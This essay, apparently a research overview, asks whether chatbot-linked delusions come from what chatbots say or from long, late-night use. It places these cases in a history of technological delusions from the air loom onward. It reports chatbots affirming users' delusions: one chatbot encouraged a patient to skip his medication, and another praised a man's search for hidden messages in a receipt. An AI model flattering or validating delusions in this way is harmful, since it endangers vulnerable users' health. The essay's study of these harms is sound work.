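# AI-linked delusions: harm from what a chatbot says and harm from the medium itself

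## What is the difference between harm from content and harm from the medium?

An AI-linked delusion is one whose start, growth or subject is connected to a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that composes replies to what a person types or says. Using the term doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the delusion. The press mostly writes "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard raised the possibility of such delusions in 2023, and doctors and journalists have since described people who came to believe, over long conversations, that the chatbot was conscious, that it loved them, or that it had woken them spiritually. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) puts that at about half a million people. The figure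 covers all users who showed such signs, and some of any 800 million people would be psychotic in a given week even without a chatbot.

If chatbots do make some people ill, the harm could come from what they say or from the time people spend with them. A chatbot's words might cause harm when, for example, a frightened man writes that his neighbours are watching him and the chatbot agrees. Long use might also cause harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning for three weeks loses sleep and company, and that can harm a vulnerable person whatever the conversation was about. Which explanation a developer believes will determine whether they rewrite the replies or worry about session length and night-time use.

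### Delusions, themes and ordinary false beliefs

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It may include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there) and disordered thought. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that the person's community does not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives clinical examples. One woman was certain that a man loved her and was sending her proof through the licence plates of cars from a certain state and through the colour purple. Another insisted that she had died two weeks earlier, and anxiously asked whether the hospital was heaven.

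That working definition is cruder than it looks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes two definitions from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on faulty inference about the outside world, that a person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what nearly everyone else believes. The chapter on psychotic disorders defines delusions only as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The second definition doesn't require the belief to be false, which makes sense because a man may have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right. In 1913 Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher, listed certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content as rough guides, but he still thought it "superficial and wrong" to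 define a delusion as a false belief that nobody can correct. Other writers add that delusions tend to preoccupy and distress people and to damage their work and friendships.

A false belief is not necessarily a delusion, and much of the confusion about chatbots comes from treating the two as the same. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls a hoax from the last days of the Soviet Union, in which a performance artist argued on television that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he became one. Many viewers believed it because they trusted a source that had always been official, not because they were ill. Alexander also has a relative who has rebuilt the theory of evolution out of quantum mechanics. This man is a happily married, retired businessman with no sign of mental illness. When Alexander asked his readers about people close to them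 who had shown signs of AI psychosis, 16 of the 60 cases he could classify were people with odd new ideas but otherwise mostly normal lives.

Under the community clause, psychiatrists do not count a belief as a delusion if a culture or subculture shares it, so a person who adopts a wild conspiracy theory from a forum with a million members is not considered deluded. Alexander asks whether it is a real difference or "an accounting convention" that a thousand people who share one crazy belief are not psychotic, while a thousand people who each have their own are. Philosophers have also objected that the clause rules out group delusions by definition. The objection is relevant to chatbots because a private conversation that adapts to one person tends to produce beliefs that nobody else holds. An equally mistaken belief is therefore more likely to be called a delusion if it comes from a chatbot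 than if it comes from a forum.

We also need to distinguish the form of a delusion from its theme. The form is the general pattern, such as a belief that someone is persecuting you, that something controls your thoughts, that hidden messages are meant for you, or that you have a great mission. The theme is the specific detail. An eighteenth-century patient might fear demons and a modern one a hacked phone, but both have a delusion of persecution. (The DSM-5 uses "theme" for the general patterns instead.) Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, find that the broad forms stay stable across periods while the themes change with the culture, a principle psychiatrists call pathoplasticity. They also warn that the new themes make diagnosis harder. Phones do collect data on their owners, so a clinician has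 to distinguish a reasonable worry about privacy from a stubborn conspiracy belief, and both from a delusion.

### Four explanations of the same case

A young man's conviction that a chatbot has given him a secret mission could have at least four explanations.

Content harm is harm that would change if the chatbot's words changed and everything else about the use stayed the same. Suppose a man stays up night after night talking to a chatbot that affirms his belief that he has a mission. If the replies had questioned the mission, he would be better off, even if he had stayed up just as many nights.

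Harm from the medium is harm that would change if the words stayed the same but the channel or pattern of use changed. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, the psychiatrist John Torous says that even where AI does look like the trigger, he often sees people staying up all night and withdrawing from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. On this account, the young man could have read the same replies in short daytime sessions without being harmed.

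The chatbot may also have done nothing more than supply the delusion's theme. As Torous points out, nobody thinks that television makes people psychotic because some patients hear it talking to them. People can even have delusions about a technology they have never used. Bokhari and colleagues cite several reports of patients who had internet delusions although they did not know their way around computers or the internet. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose delusions involved AI but whose notes mentioned no use of a chatbot. Some may still have used one, since many doctors will not have asked. The study found the same number of patients whose notes did describe chatbot use that made a psychosis worse.

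In reverse causation, an illness that is already starting leads to heavy chatbot use. Early psychosis often brings a feeling that something strange and important is going on, and people try to find out what. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions early on, and that chatbots can now take the search engine's place. The hours of conversation would then be a symptom of the illness. Drug use can also make the cause unclear. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient had turned to the chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, so another possible cause was present before the long conversations began.

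A case can fit more than one of these categories. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old they treated, who already believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" from online media when he entered a clinic for first-episode psychosis. As far as his parents and doctors could tell, his evenings with a chatbot he called Noah grew longer only afterwards. This looks like reverse causation, with the illness leading him to the chatbot. But when he voiced doubts about his medication, Noah's replies supported his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses, and the drug seemed not to work. The content of the replies may therefore have made his illness harder to treat.

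### Words and use as two switches

The definitions of content harm and medium harm are counterfactual, meaning that each compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Let Y(c,m) be the risk of harm when a group of people receives content c under pattern of use m. The effect of content is the change in Y when only c changes, and the effect of the medium is the change in Y when only m changes.

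The following numbers are invented. They stand for new or worsened delusions per 100,000 users in a year.

| Invented example | Brief use | Open-ended use |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious replies | 1 | 2 |
| Affirming replies | 2 | 8 |

Start from cautious replies and brief use, with 1 case. A switch to affirming replies adds 1 case. A switch to open-ended use, with the replies still cautious, also adds 1. If the two simply added up, doing both would bring 2 extra cases and a total of 3. The table has 8, an excess of 7 over the starting point, so 5 cases belong to the combination and to neither factor alone. Epidemiologists call this an interaction, and the sum is

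Y(affirming, open-ended) − Y(affirming, brief) − Y(cautious, open-ended) + Y(cautious, brief) = 8 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 5.

The result holds even if we multiply the effects instead of adding them. Each factor alone doubles the risk, so multiplying would give 4, and 8 is still twice that.

With an interaction this large, the harm can't be divided into one share due to the words and another due to the medium. Among the open-ended users with affirming replies, better replies alone would reduce the 8 cases to 2, and so would shorter use alone. Each change would prevent 6 of the 7 excess cases, so adding their separate effects gives 12, more than the total excess. A critic who attributes six-sevenths of the harm to the replies and a company that attributes six-sevenths to excessive use could both be right, based on the same figures. It makes more sense to ask how much harm a given change would prevent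 with everything else left as it is.

If either of the other two explanations, theme-only cases or reverse causation, were the whole truth, all four cells would hold the same number. Theme-only cases would occur regardless of what the chatbot said or how many hours people spent with it. Reverse causation is more likely to mislead, because Y(c,m) is the risk if somebody *set* the pattern of use, for instance at random, while a survey measures the risk among people who chose it. If people in early psychosis drift into open-ended use, heavy users will be sicker than light users even if the hours do no harm. A gap between heavy and light users in a survey is therefore not an estimate of the medium's effect.

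The numbers also average over very different people. Eight cases in 100,000 could mean a tiny risk for everyone, or a large risk for a few hundred people and none for the rest. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's prior vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with traits of the chatbot such as sycophancy, which is its tendency to agree with, praise and affirm the user beyond what the facts support. This makes the user a third variable, alongside c and m.

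### Why a chatbot blurs the line

Radio's content is easy to separate from the medium because the script exists before anyone tunes in and listeners can't change it. An experimenter can print the script, play it to one group for ten minutes and to another repeatedly for a day, and be sure that both groups heard the same words.

A chatbot computes each reply from the conversation so far, so when someone talks to it for longer, the later replies build on the earlier ones and the content changes too. The content may also affect how long people talk. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs in which conversations tended to go on longer after messages that endorsed the user's delusion or expressed romantic interest. If such messages keep people talking, an affirming reply changes the pattern of use as well as the belief.

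Augustin and colleagues describe a scale that runs from a static website, which shows everyone the same page, through a social media feed, which selects from existing posts, to a chatbot, which generates text for one person at one moment. They mention a man, known from press reports, who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The output contained praise for his eye and agreement that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis". No broadcaster could have prepared that reply in advance. The reply is dangerous content, but it exists only because the medium can take in a photograph of a receipt and respond to it.

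Harm from content is hard to separate from harm from the medium, mainly because responsiveness is a property of the medium but shows only in the chatbot's words. An experiment could try to remove responsiveness and keep the words by having one person chat with the bot while a second person, typing her own messages, receives the replies written for the first. The replies would be identical, but the second conversation would make no sense. Removing responsiveness changes what the words do, so there is no clean way to find out what effect they would have had by themselves.

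A partial solution is to let c stand for a rule for replying rather than a particular string of text. "Cautious" then means that the system questions unfounded claims whenever they come up, whatever the wording, and an experimenter can keep the rule fixed while varying the hours, the memory between sessions or the use of voice. The invented example must be read this way, because users in brief and open-ended conversations could not all be given the same sentences. However, the system may not keep following the rule throughout a long conversation. Bergson and colleagues cite simulation studies in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, did particularly badly in extended exchanges. If the system becomes less cautious after a few hundred messages, a study meant to vary only the length of conversations also varies the caution of the replies.

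Some features are still hard to classify. Chatbots pick up a user's vocabulary and sentence patterns, and could do so while disagreeing with every claim the user makes. Augustin and colleagues suggest that feeling understood may lead a person to trust a chatbot, regardless of what its replies validate. By the definitions, this would be harm from content if the harm fell when the replies kept the same claims but lost the warmth and mirroring. The harm would come from the replies' style rather than their arguments, so it would have little to do with persuasion, which works through claims and arguments.

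### An older quarrel about lessons and trucks

Education researchers have also tried to separate the effects of a medium from those of its content. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared teaching media and concluded that media "do not influence learning under any conditions". He compared a medium to a truck that delivers groceries but doesn't improve anyone's nutrition. Where pupils seemed to learn more from a computer than from a book, the computer lesson had also used a better method or different material, which explained the difference.

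Kozma (1994), in *Will Media Influence Learning?*, answered Clark with examples. In one project, 42 eleven- and twelve-year-olds used a joystick that acted like a physical force to steer a dot around a screen, for 45 minutes a day over two months. They did better on problems about force and motion than high-school students who were on average six years older and had just finished about ten weeks of textbook mechanics. Clark could reply that the exercises, the group work and the teacher explained the result, and Kozma granted that they all contributed. But he argued that the central exercise needed a machine that responds to what the pupil does. He defined a medium partly by such "processing capabilities" and thought it a mistake to separate medium from method. For media to have any influence, he wrote, "method must be confounded with medium".

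Clark answered his critics with a replaceability test, which Laing (2015) describes in *The Media Debate*. He challenged them to name a medium that nothing else could replace with the same result. For chatbots, the question is whether a human pen friend who typed the same replies, at the same speed and at any hour of the night, would do the same damage. Perhaps one would. Folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person takes on the delusion of another with whom they live in isolation, suggests that human company can do something similar. But no pen friend can go without sleep and never lose patience, and there could not be one for every user. If only a machine can cause a harm in practice, it seems to me too strict to attribute that harm to the words alone.

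 The machine belongs in the explanation of any harm that, in practice, only a machine can deliver, even when the words carry it.

Clark's warning about method holds up better than his conclusion. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined the studies in two meta-analyses that had found ChatGPT to improve learning. Many of those studies had changed the teaching as well as the tool, or reported too little to show whether they had. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, audited part of the same literature. They found that only a small minority of experiments had described the treatment and control group clearly enough, and measured learning well enough, for the results to be interpreted. In psychiatry, as in schools, comparing chatbot users with non-users changes both the content and the medium, so the comparison can't separate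 their effects.

Marshall McLuhan, in *Understanding Media* (1964), took the opposite side from Clark. By "the medium is the message" he meant that what matters about a technology is the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings into human affairs. Railways created new kinds of cities whatever freight they carried, and electric light changes life whether people use it for brain surgery or night baseball. He thought content mostly blinds us to the medium. In the notation above, with harm in place of learning, Clark holds that m makes no difference once c is fixed, McLuhan comes close to holding that c makes no difference once m is fixed, and Kozma expects the two to work jointly. But McLuhan's examples concern whole societies. A railway that carries explosives may lead to the same suburbs as one that carries coal, but the cargo still matters a great deal to the people who live beside the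 track. Researchers who study chatbots can apply his idea by varying how fast the replies come, at what hours, and for how long.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Replacing a chatbot's model comes closest to changing only its words, because a company can do it overnight while users keep their habits for a while. In the Vanderbilt records, 24 of the 28 cases of chatbot use that worsened psychosis date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a known sycophancy problem. This is consistent with harm from content, but the period after the release covers more than half of the months that Bergson and colleagues searched. More people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them. The researchers say that their design cannot establish causation.

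Hours of use are weaker evidence of harm from the medium than they seem, because we would expect the heaviest users to be the sickest whether heavy use causes illness or illness causes heavy use. Dated chat logs can help establish which came first. But psychosis often develops over months, so heavy use may begin before the diagnosis but after the illness has started.

Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot could not show whether the content or the medium caused the harm, because the person loses the replies and the hours of use at once. It would count only against the explanations that the chatbot merely supplied the delusion's theme or that the illness led to the chatbot use. In folie à deux, according to Astral Codex Ten, separation is usually enough to cure the person who adopted the other's delusion, whereas Torous expects a person who is developing schizophrenia to go on developing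 it without the chatbot. Treatment also makes recovery harder to interpret. The 19-year-old with Noah improved over about three months in which he used the chatbot less and also received his medication by injection. A better test would change the replies but keep the hours the same, or cut the hours but keep the way the chatbot replies.

| Explanation | Model version | Hours of use | Non-users | Order of events | Recovery after stopping |
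|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content harm | More affirming versions do more harm at equal hours | Matter mainly as exposure to harmful replies | Escape this harm | Affirming replies, then firmer belief | Likely, but a belief may outlast the chats |
| Medium harm | Little difference if use stays the same | Risk rises even with cautious replies | Escape this harm | Long use and lost sleep, then symptoms | Likely once sleep and company return |
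| Theme only | No difference in risk | No relation to risk | Also have delusions about AI | No fixed order | None from stopping alone |
| Reverse causation | No difference in risk | Sicker people use it more | Fall ill too, often with other themes | Early symptoms, then heavy use | None from stopping alone |
| Content and medium combined | Largest difference among heavy users | Steepest rise with affirming versions | Escape this harm | Belief and use grow together | Likely, and either change alone should help |

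## How have delusions taken up earlier technologies?

Patients had delusions about machines long before any machine could reply to them. If chatbots only supply a theme for delusions, they are the latest in a series of technologies that have done so, from the electrical batteries of the 1790s to radio, television and the internet. Psychiatrists have written about such delusions for two hundred years, mostly in reports of one to five patients, with a few studies of hospital files.

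### The air loom and the influencing machine

Bethlem Hospital in London admitted James Tilly Matthews in January 1797 and placed him among its incurable patients a year later. In 1809 his relatives went to court to free him. Two physicians who had visited him several times swore that he was sane, but eight others swore that he was deranged, and he remained in the hospital. John Haslam, the hospital's apothecary, described Matthews's beliefs in *Illustrations of Madness* (1810), partly to ridicule the two physicians. The first detailed account of a technological delusion is therefore a single case told by one side in a dispute, though it includes passages Haslam copied from Matthews's own manuscript.

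Matthews believed that a gang of four men and three women worked a machine called the air loom from an apartment near London Wall. They fed it gases and vapours, and it acted on him through a magnetic fluid. They used "kiteing" to lift an idea into his brain and keep it floating there for hours while he tried to think of something else, and "brain-sayings" to speak to him without sound. "Lobster-cracking" squeezed the fluid around his body until his circulation stopped. A psychiatrist today would recognise the experiences he attributed to the machine: thoughts that seem to come from outside, silent messages, and a body under someone else's control.

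Fuchs, in *Being a Psycho-Machine*, traces the air loom's parts to the mechanised textile industry, the new chemistry of gases, and mesmerism, a system of healing that claimed to direct an invisible magnetic fluid into the sick. Matthews had come across mesmerism while working in Paris. According to Haslam, Matthews first heard of "brain-sayings" in a French prison, where an acquaintance asked whether he knew the art of talking with his brains and told him it was done with a magnet. Matthews later decided that a cluster of upright cylinders on the air loom exactly matched a picture of an electrical battery in an encyclopaedia.

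A century later, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described a whole class of such machines in *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919). His main case was a 31-year-old former philosophy student he called Natalija A. For six and a half years she had felt that an electrical machine made in Berlin was influencing her. She said it had the shape of her body, and that when someone struck it she felt the blow in the same place. She believed the man behind it was a college professor whose courtship she had refused.

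Tausk thought that the machine stood for the patient's own body, especially the genitals. His account of how the delusion develops doesn't depend on that theory, and it bears directly on what causes the delusion. Many patients had the same complaints as those who blamed a machine, but they blamed telepathy, suggestion or nobody at all. He concluded that strange sensations come first, then the belief that a person is causing them, and finally the machine, as an explanation. Natalija A. told him that the professor had tried suggestion on her and had turned to the machine only when that failed.

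If Tausk was right, the machine can't have caused the illness, because it enters the patient's thinking at the end. But his evidence was thin. He admitted he had never seen any patient go through the whole sequence, and compared himself to someone who works out the life cycle of a parasite from single stages in different blood cells. Natalija A. was also recalling events from years before.

### A century of hospital files

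Single cases can't show a trend, so later researchers sampled old hospital files. *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000* (Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur, 2008) randomly sampled 120 records of patients with schizophrenia on their first admission to the city's psychiatric hospital. Delusions of outside influence and control and delusions with technical themes became more common after radio spread in Slovenia in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008) quotes the researchers' view that the increase was much larger with television. They wondered whether the effects of the two technologies had added up, or whether pictures and sound together gave patients more material for their delusions.

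The sample was ten records per decade, so each patient counts for ten percentage points. An increase from two patients in one decade to five in the next would raise the rate from 20% to 50%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. Pooling several decades makes the comparison more reliable, though the numbers are still small.

A bigger difficulty is that psychiatry changed at the same time as broadcasting. In the 1950s Slovenian psychiatrists took up the ideas of Kurt Schneider, a German psychiatrist who had listed "first-rank symptoms" that he considered characteristic of schizophrenia. Škodlar and colleagues found a striking increase in these symptoms afterwards. Schneider's list includes the feeling that outside forces control one's body, mind or emotions, the same delusion that became much more common after television. Doctors now had a new reason to ask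 about control and record the answers. A doctor who asks about control will also hear more about the means, such as a transmitter in the wall. This objection doesn't apply to the smaller increase after radio, which came about three decades earlier.

The choice of patients could also make technical themes look more common than they are. *Technical Delusions in Schizophrenia* quotes the psychiatrist Alfred Kraus, who observed that technical delusions are not the most frequent in schizophrenia but carry relatively high weight in its diagnosis. If Slovenian doctors took a delusion about a machine as a sign of schizophrenia, a sample of patients with that diagnosis would overrepresent such delusions.

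The main American figures come from a state hospital in Pennsylvania, where researchers sampled the files of 102 delusional patients discharged between 1913 and 1999. About three-quarters had delusions of persecution. The researchers compared the 51 patients who left before 1950 with the 51 who left later and found only two differences in the themes of their delusions. More of the later patients felt persecuted, and more believed that someone was spying on them. Only twelve patients held the belief about spying, and the reported test result implies that ten of them were in the later group. Bokhari and colleagues cite this work as showing that delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar increased over the century, which is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

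Ten patients feared spies after 1950, but the Cold War could explain their fears as much as hidden microphones could. The dates are also imprecise, because patients in the earlier group had spent more than twelve years in the hospital on average. A man who left in 1948 might have formed his delusion before he ever heard a radio.

### Internet delusions and the Truman Show

Delusions about the internet entered the medical literature within a few years of the web's public launch. In 1997 Tan and colleagues described a patient in Canada who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. Two years later, in *Delusions About the Internet*, Catalano and colleagues described two men who believed that the internet controlled them. The paper proposed a new subtype of a known illness. In *Internet delusions* (2006), Lerner, Libov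 and Witztum described two patients whose first psychosis concerned the internet, but regarded the cases as only "modified delusions of persecution, broadcasting and control".

Vaughan Bell and colleagues thought the theme mattered more than that. In 2005 they published four cases, which a member of the same research group summarises on the blog Mind Hacks. One woman, who had begun to have paranoid thoughts, searched the web for an ingredient listed on a chewing-gum packet. The pages she found convinced her that she had discovered a secret terrorist network and that the authorities were watching her through phone taps and hidden cameras. The blogger remarks that another search engine would presumably have found other pages and given her a different delusion.

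Her suspicions came before the search, so the internet didn't start the illness, but it did supply the story of her delusion. Among the older cases, hers is the closest to a conversation with a chatbot, because what she read depended on what she typed. Unlike a chatbot's replies, though, the pages were written before she searched and did not change to suit her next question.

Bell's group also saw an advantage in technical themes, because a patient and a therapist can check what a computer can do, but nobody can set a limit to a spirit's powers. Bokhari and colleagues describe one of the cases, in which a patient and therapist used the internet together to test the patient's belief and disproved it.

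Nitzan and colleagues came closest to claiming that technology use itself did harm, in three cases from Israel published in 2011. The patients had no psychiatric history and little experience with technology. They were lonely or had recently lost someone, and they had formed intense relationships with strangers online. Either the medium or what the strangers wrote could plausibly have harmed them. But with three patients and no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the online contact contributed anything beyond the loneliness.

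The theme of the Truman Show delusion came from a story, the 1998 film The Truman Show, about a man who doesn't know his whole life is a television programme. In 2012 Joel Gold and Ian Gold described five patients who believed that someone was filming and broadcasting their lives, and who mentioned the film themselves. The Golds saw the delusion as a modern mixture of persecution, grandeur and self-reference. They suggested that people have a "Suspicion System", a mental mechanism for detecting social threats, which goes wrong in psychosis. A patient could take up the theme by watching the film or hearing about it.

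These six publications cover 17 patients in total. Doctors write up cases because they are unusual, as Bokhari and colleagues acknowledge, so the reports show that such delusions exist but not how common they are.

### Technology in half of recent delusions

The best recent numbers come from Los Angeles, where University of California researchers read the notes of all 228 patients who entered a day programme for psychotic disorders between December 2016 and May 2024. The notes recorded delusions in 201 patients, and 104 of those (51.7%) had delusions involving new technology. Forty patients believed that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi. Another 21 believed in hidden cameras, microphones or other devices, and 11 had some version of the Truman Show delusion. Around a quarter of the 104 had delusions about social media. One woman became frightened when the Twitter app on her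 phone changed its name to X.

The odds that a patient had a technological delusion rose by about 15% with each admission year. Bokhari and colleagues give the odds ratio as 1.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.31. Over eight yearly steps the increase compounds:

1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1, with a range from 1.01⁸ ≈ 1.1 to 1.31⁸ ≈ 8.7.

The best estimate is therefore that the odds tripled, but the data fit anything from almost no change to nearly a ninefold increase. Tripled odds mean a smaller rise in the share of delusional patients with a technological theme. If that share was 52%, the overall figure, in the middle of the period, it would have risen from about 38% at the start to about 65% at the end.

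Chatbots can explain little of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, 72 months into the 90-month study period, and GPT-4o in the last month. None of the researchers' categories of delusion concerned chatbots. Their statistical model fits a single steady trend to the whole period, so it can't show whether the pace changed after 2022.

Some of the increase may be due to the treatment team, which the researchers say became more aware of technology delusions over the eight years and may have asked about them more often. The researchers also counted any delusion that mentioned new technology, whatever its form. A woman who believed that her brothers were monitoring her would be counted if she thought they did it through her phone, which is how most people now would imagine being monitored.

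### Does technology change only the vocabulary?

Most of these psychiatrists explain their cases by pathoplasticity, the idea that delusions keep the same forms while their themes change. On this view, Matthews, Natalija A. and the man with the hacked router have the same kind of illness, though their delusions involve different machines.

The best evidence that hearing about a technology can be enough for it to enter a delusion is the patients who had internet delusions but knew little about using the internet. If time online produced such delusions, these patients should not have had them. They must have picked up the idea from news and conversation, much as Matthews heard about the magnet from an acquaintance in prison. Bell's group noted that internet delusions appeared only after the internet had become prominent in the culture, which also suggests that hearing about it can be enough.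 The patients at Vanderbilt who had delusions about AI and no recorded chatbot use may be a recent example.

Mason, Stevenson and Freedman (2014), in *Ever-present threats from information technology*, found that almost all the published cases shared "a relative lack of familiarity" with technology and the internet, which doesn't mean the patients had never used them. Even a patient who had never touched a computer would show only that someone can have a delusion about computers without using one, and computers could still harm other people who do use them.

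Unfamiliarity with a technology might be part of the problem. Mason and colleagues wrote a questionnaire on "cyber-paranoia", meaning unrealistic fears of attack through information technology, and gave it to 181 people who were not selected as patients. Among the 131 who did not work in computing, cyber-paranoia had almost no correlation with general paranoia (0.01) and was higher in those who had used the internet for fewer years (−0.41). Among the 50 computing professionals, it was correlated with general paranoia (0.59). The researchers suggest that among people who know technology well, only the generally suspicious fear it, while other people's fears depend more on how little they know about it.

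Age complicates this reading, because older people in the general group scored higher on cyber-paranoia and also used the internet less. Several questions measured ordinary worry, such as whether computers are changing children's brains for the worse. The results might explain why people who don't understand routers would be suspicious of them, but the questionnaire measured opinions, not delusions.

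Hirjak and Fuchs (2010), in *Delusions of technical alien control*, thought these delusions were more than old fears with new names. They described three patients with schizophrenia who felt controlled by some form of contemporary technology. Before such a delusion forms, they argue, patients may already feel detached from their own bodies and experience their thoughts as if they were objects. Modern technology fits these feelings unusually well. Its workings are hidden, it acts across any distance, and it easily produces the sight and sound of things that aren't there. It also makes mental processes look like things. Once a machine can store a voice or a memory, it is easier to imagine that one's own thoughts are stored in one.

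This could mean that patients choose technology because it suits what they already feel, or that living among such machines changes what psychosis feels like. Hirjak and Fuchs argue mainly for the first explanation and call it consistent with pathoplasticity, so their opposition is milder than is sometimes claimed. Bokhari and colleagues treat the second as the central open question.

The idea that patients choose machines that suit them has some merit. Fuchs lists the technologies that have entered delusions since Matthews: electromagnetism, telegraphy, film, radio, lasers, computers and the internet. Nearly all of them carry signals or work invisibly. Bicycles and refrigerators also spread through whole societies, but they are not on the list. Pathoplasticity by itself doesn't explain why patients would fear the radio more than the refrigerator. Matthews even altered a visible machine,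 the loom, to fit this pattern by having it weave with fine threads of invisible fluid.

But the same argument applies to demons. Fuchs says that before the Industrial Revolution, patients blamed magic, demons or the devil for the feeling that something was controlling them. A demon also works unseen and at a distance, and can put thoughts into a person's head. The properties Hirjak and Fuchs describe may explain how technology could replace demons in these delusions without giving patients any experience that a seventeenth-century patient could not have had.

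Evidence that technology changes the experience itself is hard to find. The most suggestive is Tausk's remark about patients who believed a machine made them see pictures. They usually took the machine for a magic lantern or a cinematograph, and they saw the pictures flat, on a wall or a windowpane, whereas typical visual hallucinations have depth. The projector may have shaped the hallucinations, or patients who already saw flat pictures may have blamed a projector because it would explain them. Tausk gives no numbers. A count of flat hallucinations before and after the first cinemas opened would help to decide between these readings, but the hospital studies concentrated on delusions.

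The hospital records also pose a problem for pathoplasticity, because the forms of delusion, as distinct from the themes, did not stay constant. In Ljubljana, delusions of persecution and self-reference became markedly more common after the political changes of 1941, as did delusions of control after the arrival of radio and television. In Pennsylvania, delusions of persecution increased after 1950. A defender of pathoplasticity can reply, probably correctly, that patients still draw on the same short list of forms and only the proportions have changed. But that is a weaker claim than the one psychiatrists usually make, and it allows for a technology to make one form of delusion more common at the expense of others.

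Bokhari and colleagues also object that pathoplasticity, the principle that organises their own review, risks explaining everything, because any new technological theme can be read as confirming it. The Korean study *Nature of Persecutors and Their Behaviors in the Delusions of Schizophrenia* illustrates the problem. It compared the hospital records of 124 patients from 1996 to 2000 and from 2006 to 2010, a period in which much of South Korea went online. Overall, neither the persecutors nor what they did to the patients had changed. The researchers suggested that ten years may be too short to see a change. They may be right, since a patient can keep the same persecutor, such as a jealous neighbour, while the supposed method changes from the telephone to the router. But if a change in themes confirms the principle and the absence of change only means we should wait longer, no result could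 count against it.

For a fair test, researchers would have to register in advance which themes they expect to appear and disappear with which technologies. Bokhari and colleagues call for this and report that nobody has done it. It is easy to predict that a popular new device will turn up in somebody's delusions, but harder to predict how many years an old one will take to drop out. The Los Angeles researchers partly met this standard by stating two hypotheses. They correctly expected technological themes to increase over the years. They also expected younger patients to have more of these themes, but age made no difference.

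### The number of people who fall ill

All the hospital studies began with people who were already ill, so they can show, with the reservations above, that the themes of delusions change with technology, but not whether technology changes how many people become psychotic.

The Los Angeles figures could arise in two very different ways. Suppose that a city has 100 new delusional patients a year, 38 of them with technological themes, and that the share later rises to 65%. There may still be 100 patients, of whom 27 now fear their phones when they would once have feared something else. Or phones may have made 77 more people ill, all with technological themes, so that 115 of 177 patients have such themes, which is also 65%. A study of shares would give the same result whether technology had harmed nobody or had raised the number of patients by more than three-quarters.

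Some historians of psychiatry claim that schizophrenia became more common with industrialisation. *Rethinking Schizophrenia in the Context of the Person and Their Circumstances* summarises Edward Hare and Fuller Torrey's argument that it was rare or absent before the eighteenth century and increased throughout the nineteenth. Torrey and others regard Matthews as the first unmistakable case on record. But the argument relies heavily on the scarcity of earlier descriptions, and doctors may have seen such patients without writing about them in ways we would recognise. Industrialisation also changed where people lived, what they died of and whether they ended up in an asylum, so even if schizophrenia did become more common, it would be difficult to attribute the increase to machines.

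In *I tweet, therefore I am* (2025), Yang and Crespi searched for research on social media and psychosis and found thirteen papers, all of them case studies. This research does not yet show how many people used the same sites and stayed well, or how many of the patients would have fallen ill without social media.

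## Did print, radio and social media do harm apart from what they carried?

To learn whether a medium makes people ill, researchers have to compare people who had it with similar people who did not, which they can't do from hospital records. To separate the effect of the medium from that of its content, they have to vary one while keeping the other the same. They have had a few chances to make such comparisons with print, radio and social media. Hardly any of these studies measured psychosis. Most counted suicides, frightened listeners, killers or unhappy students, so they are evidence about how media do harm and only indirectly about delusions.

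### Reading addiction and imitative suicide

In the late eighteenth century, German clergymen, teachers and doctors warned of *Lesesucht*, an addiction to reading. Lending libraries had given many more people access to novels, which they read one after another, alone and often at night. Some critics objected to the content of the novels, while others thought reading itself did the damage. In 1791 Karl Gottfried Bauer blamed sluggishness, flatulence and constipation on the violent swings of imagination and feeling during reading, and on the lack of movement, which would be the same whatever the book contained.

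Nobody tested the critics' claims. People who read until two in the morning were presumably tired the next day, but the critics left no evidence that reading made more people ill. Their alarm therefore doesn't establish that either what people read or reading itself did harm.

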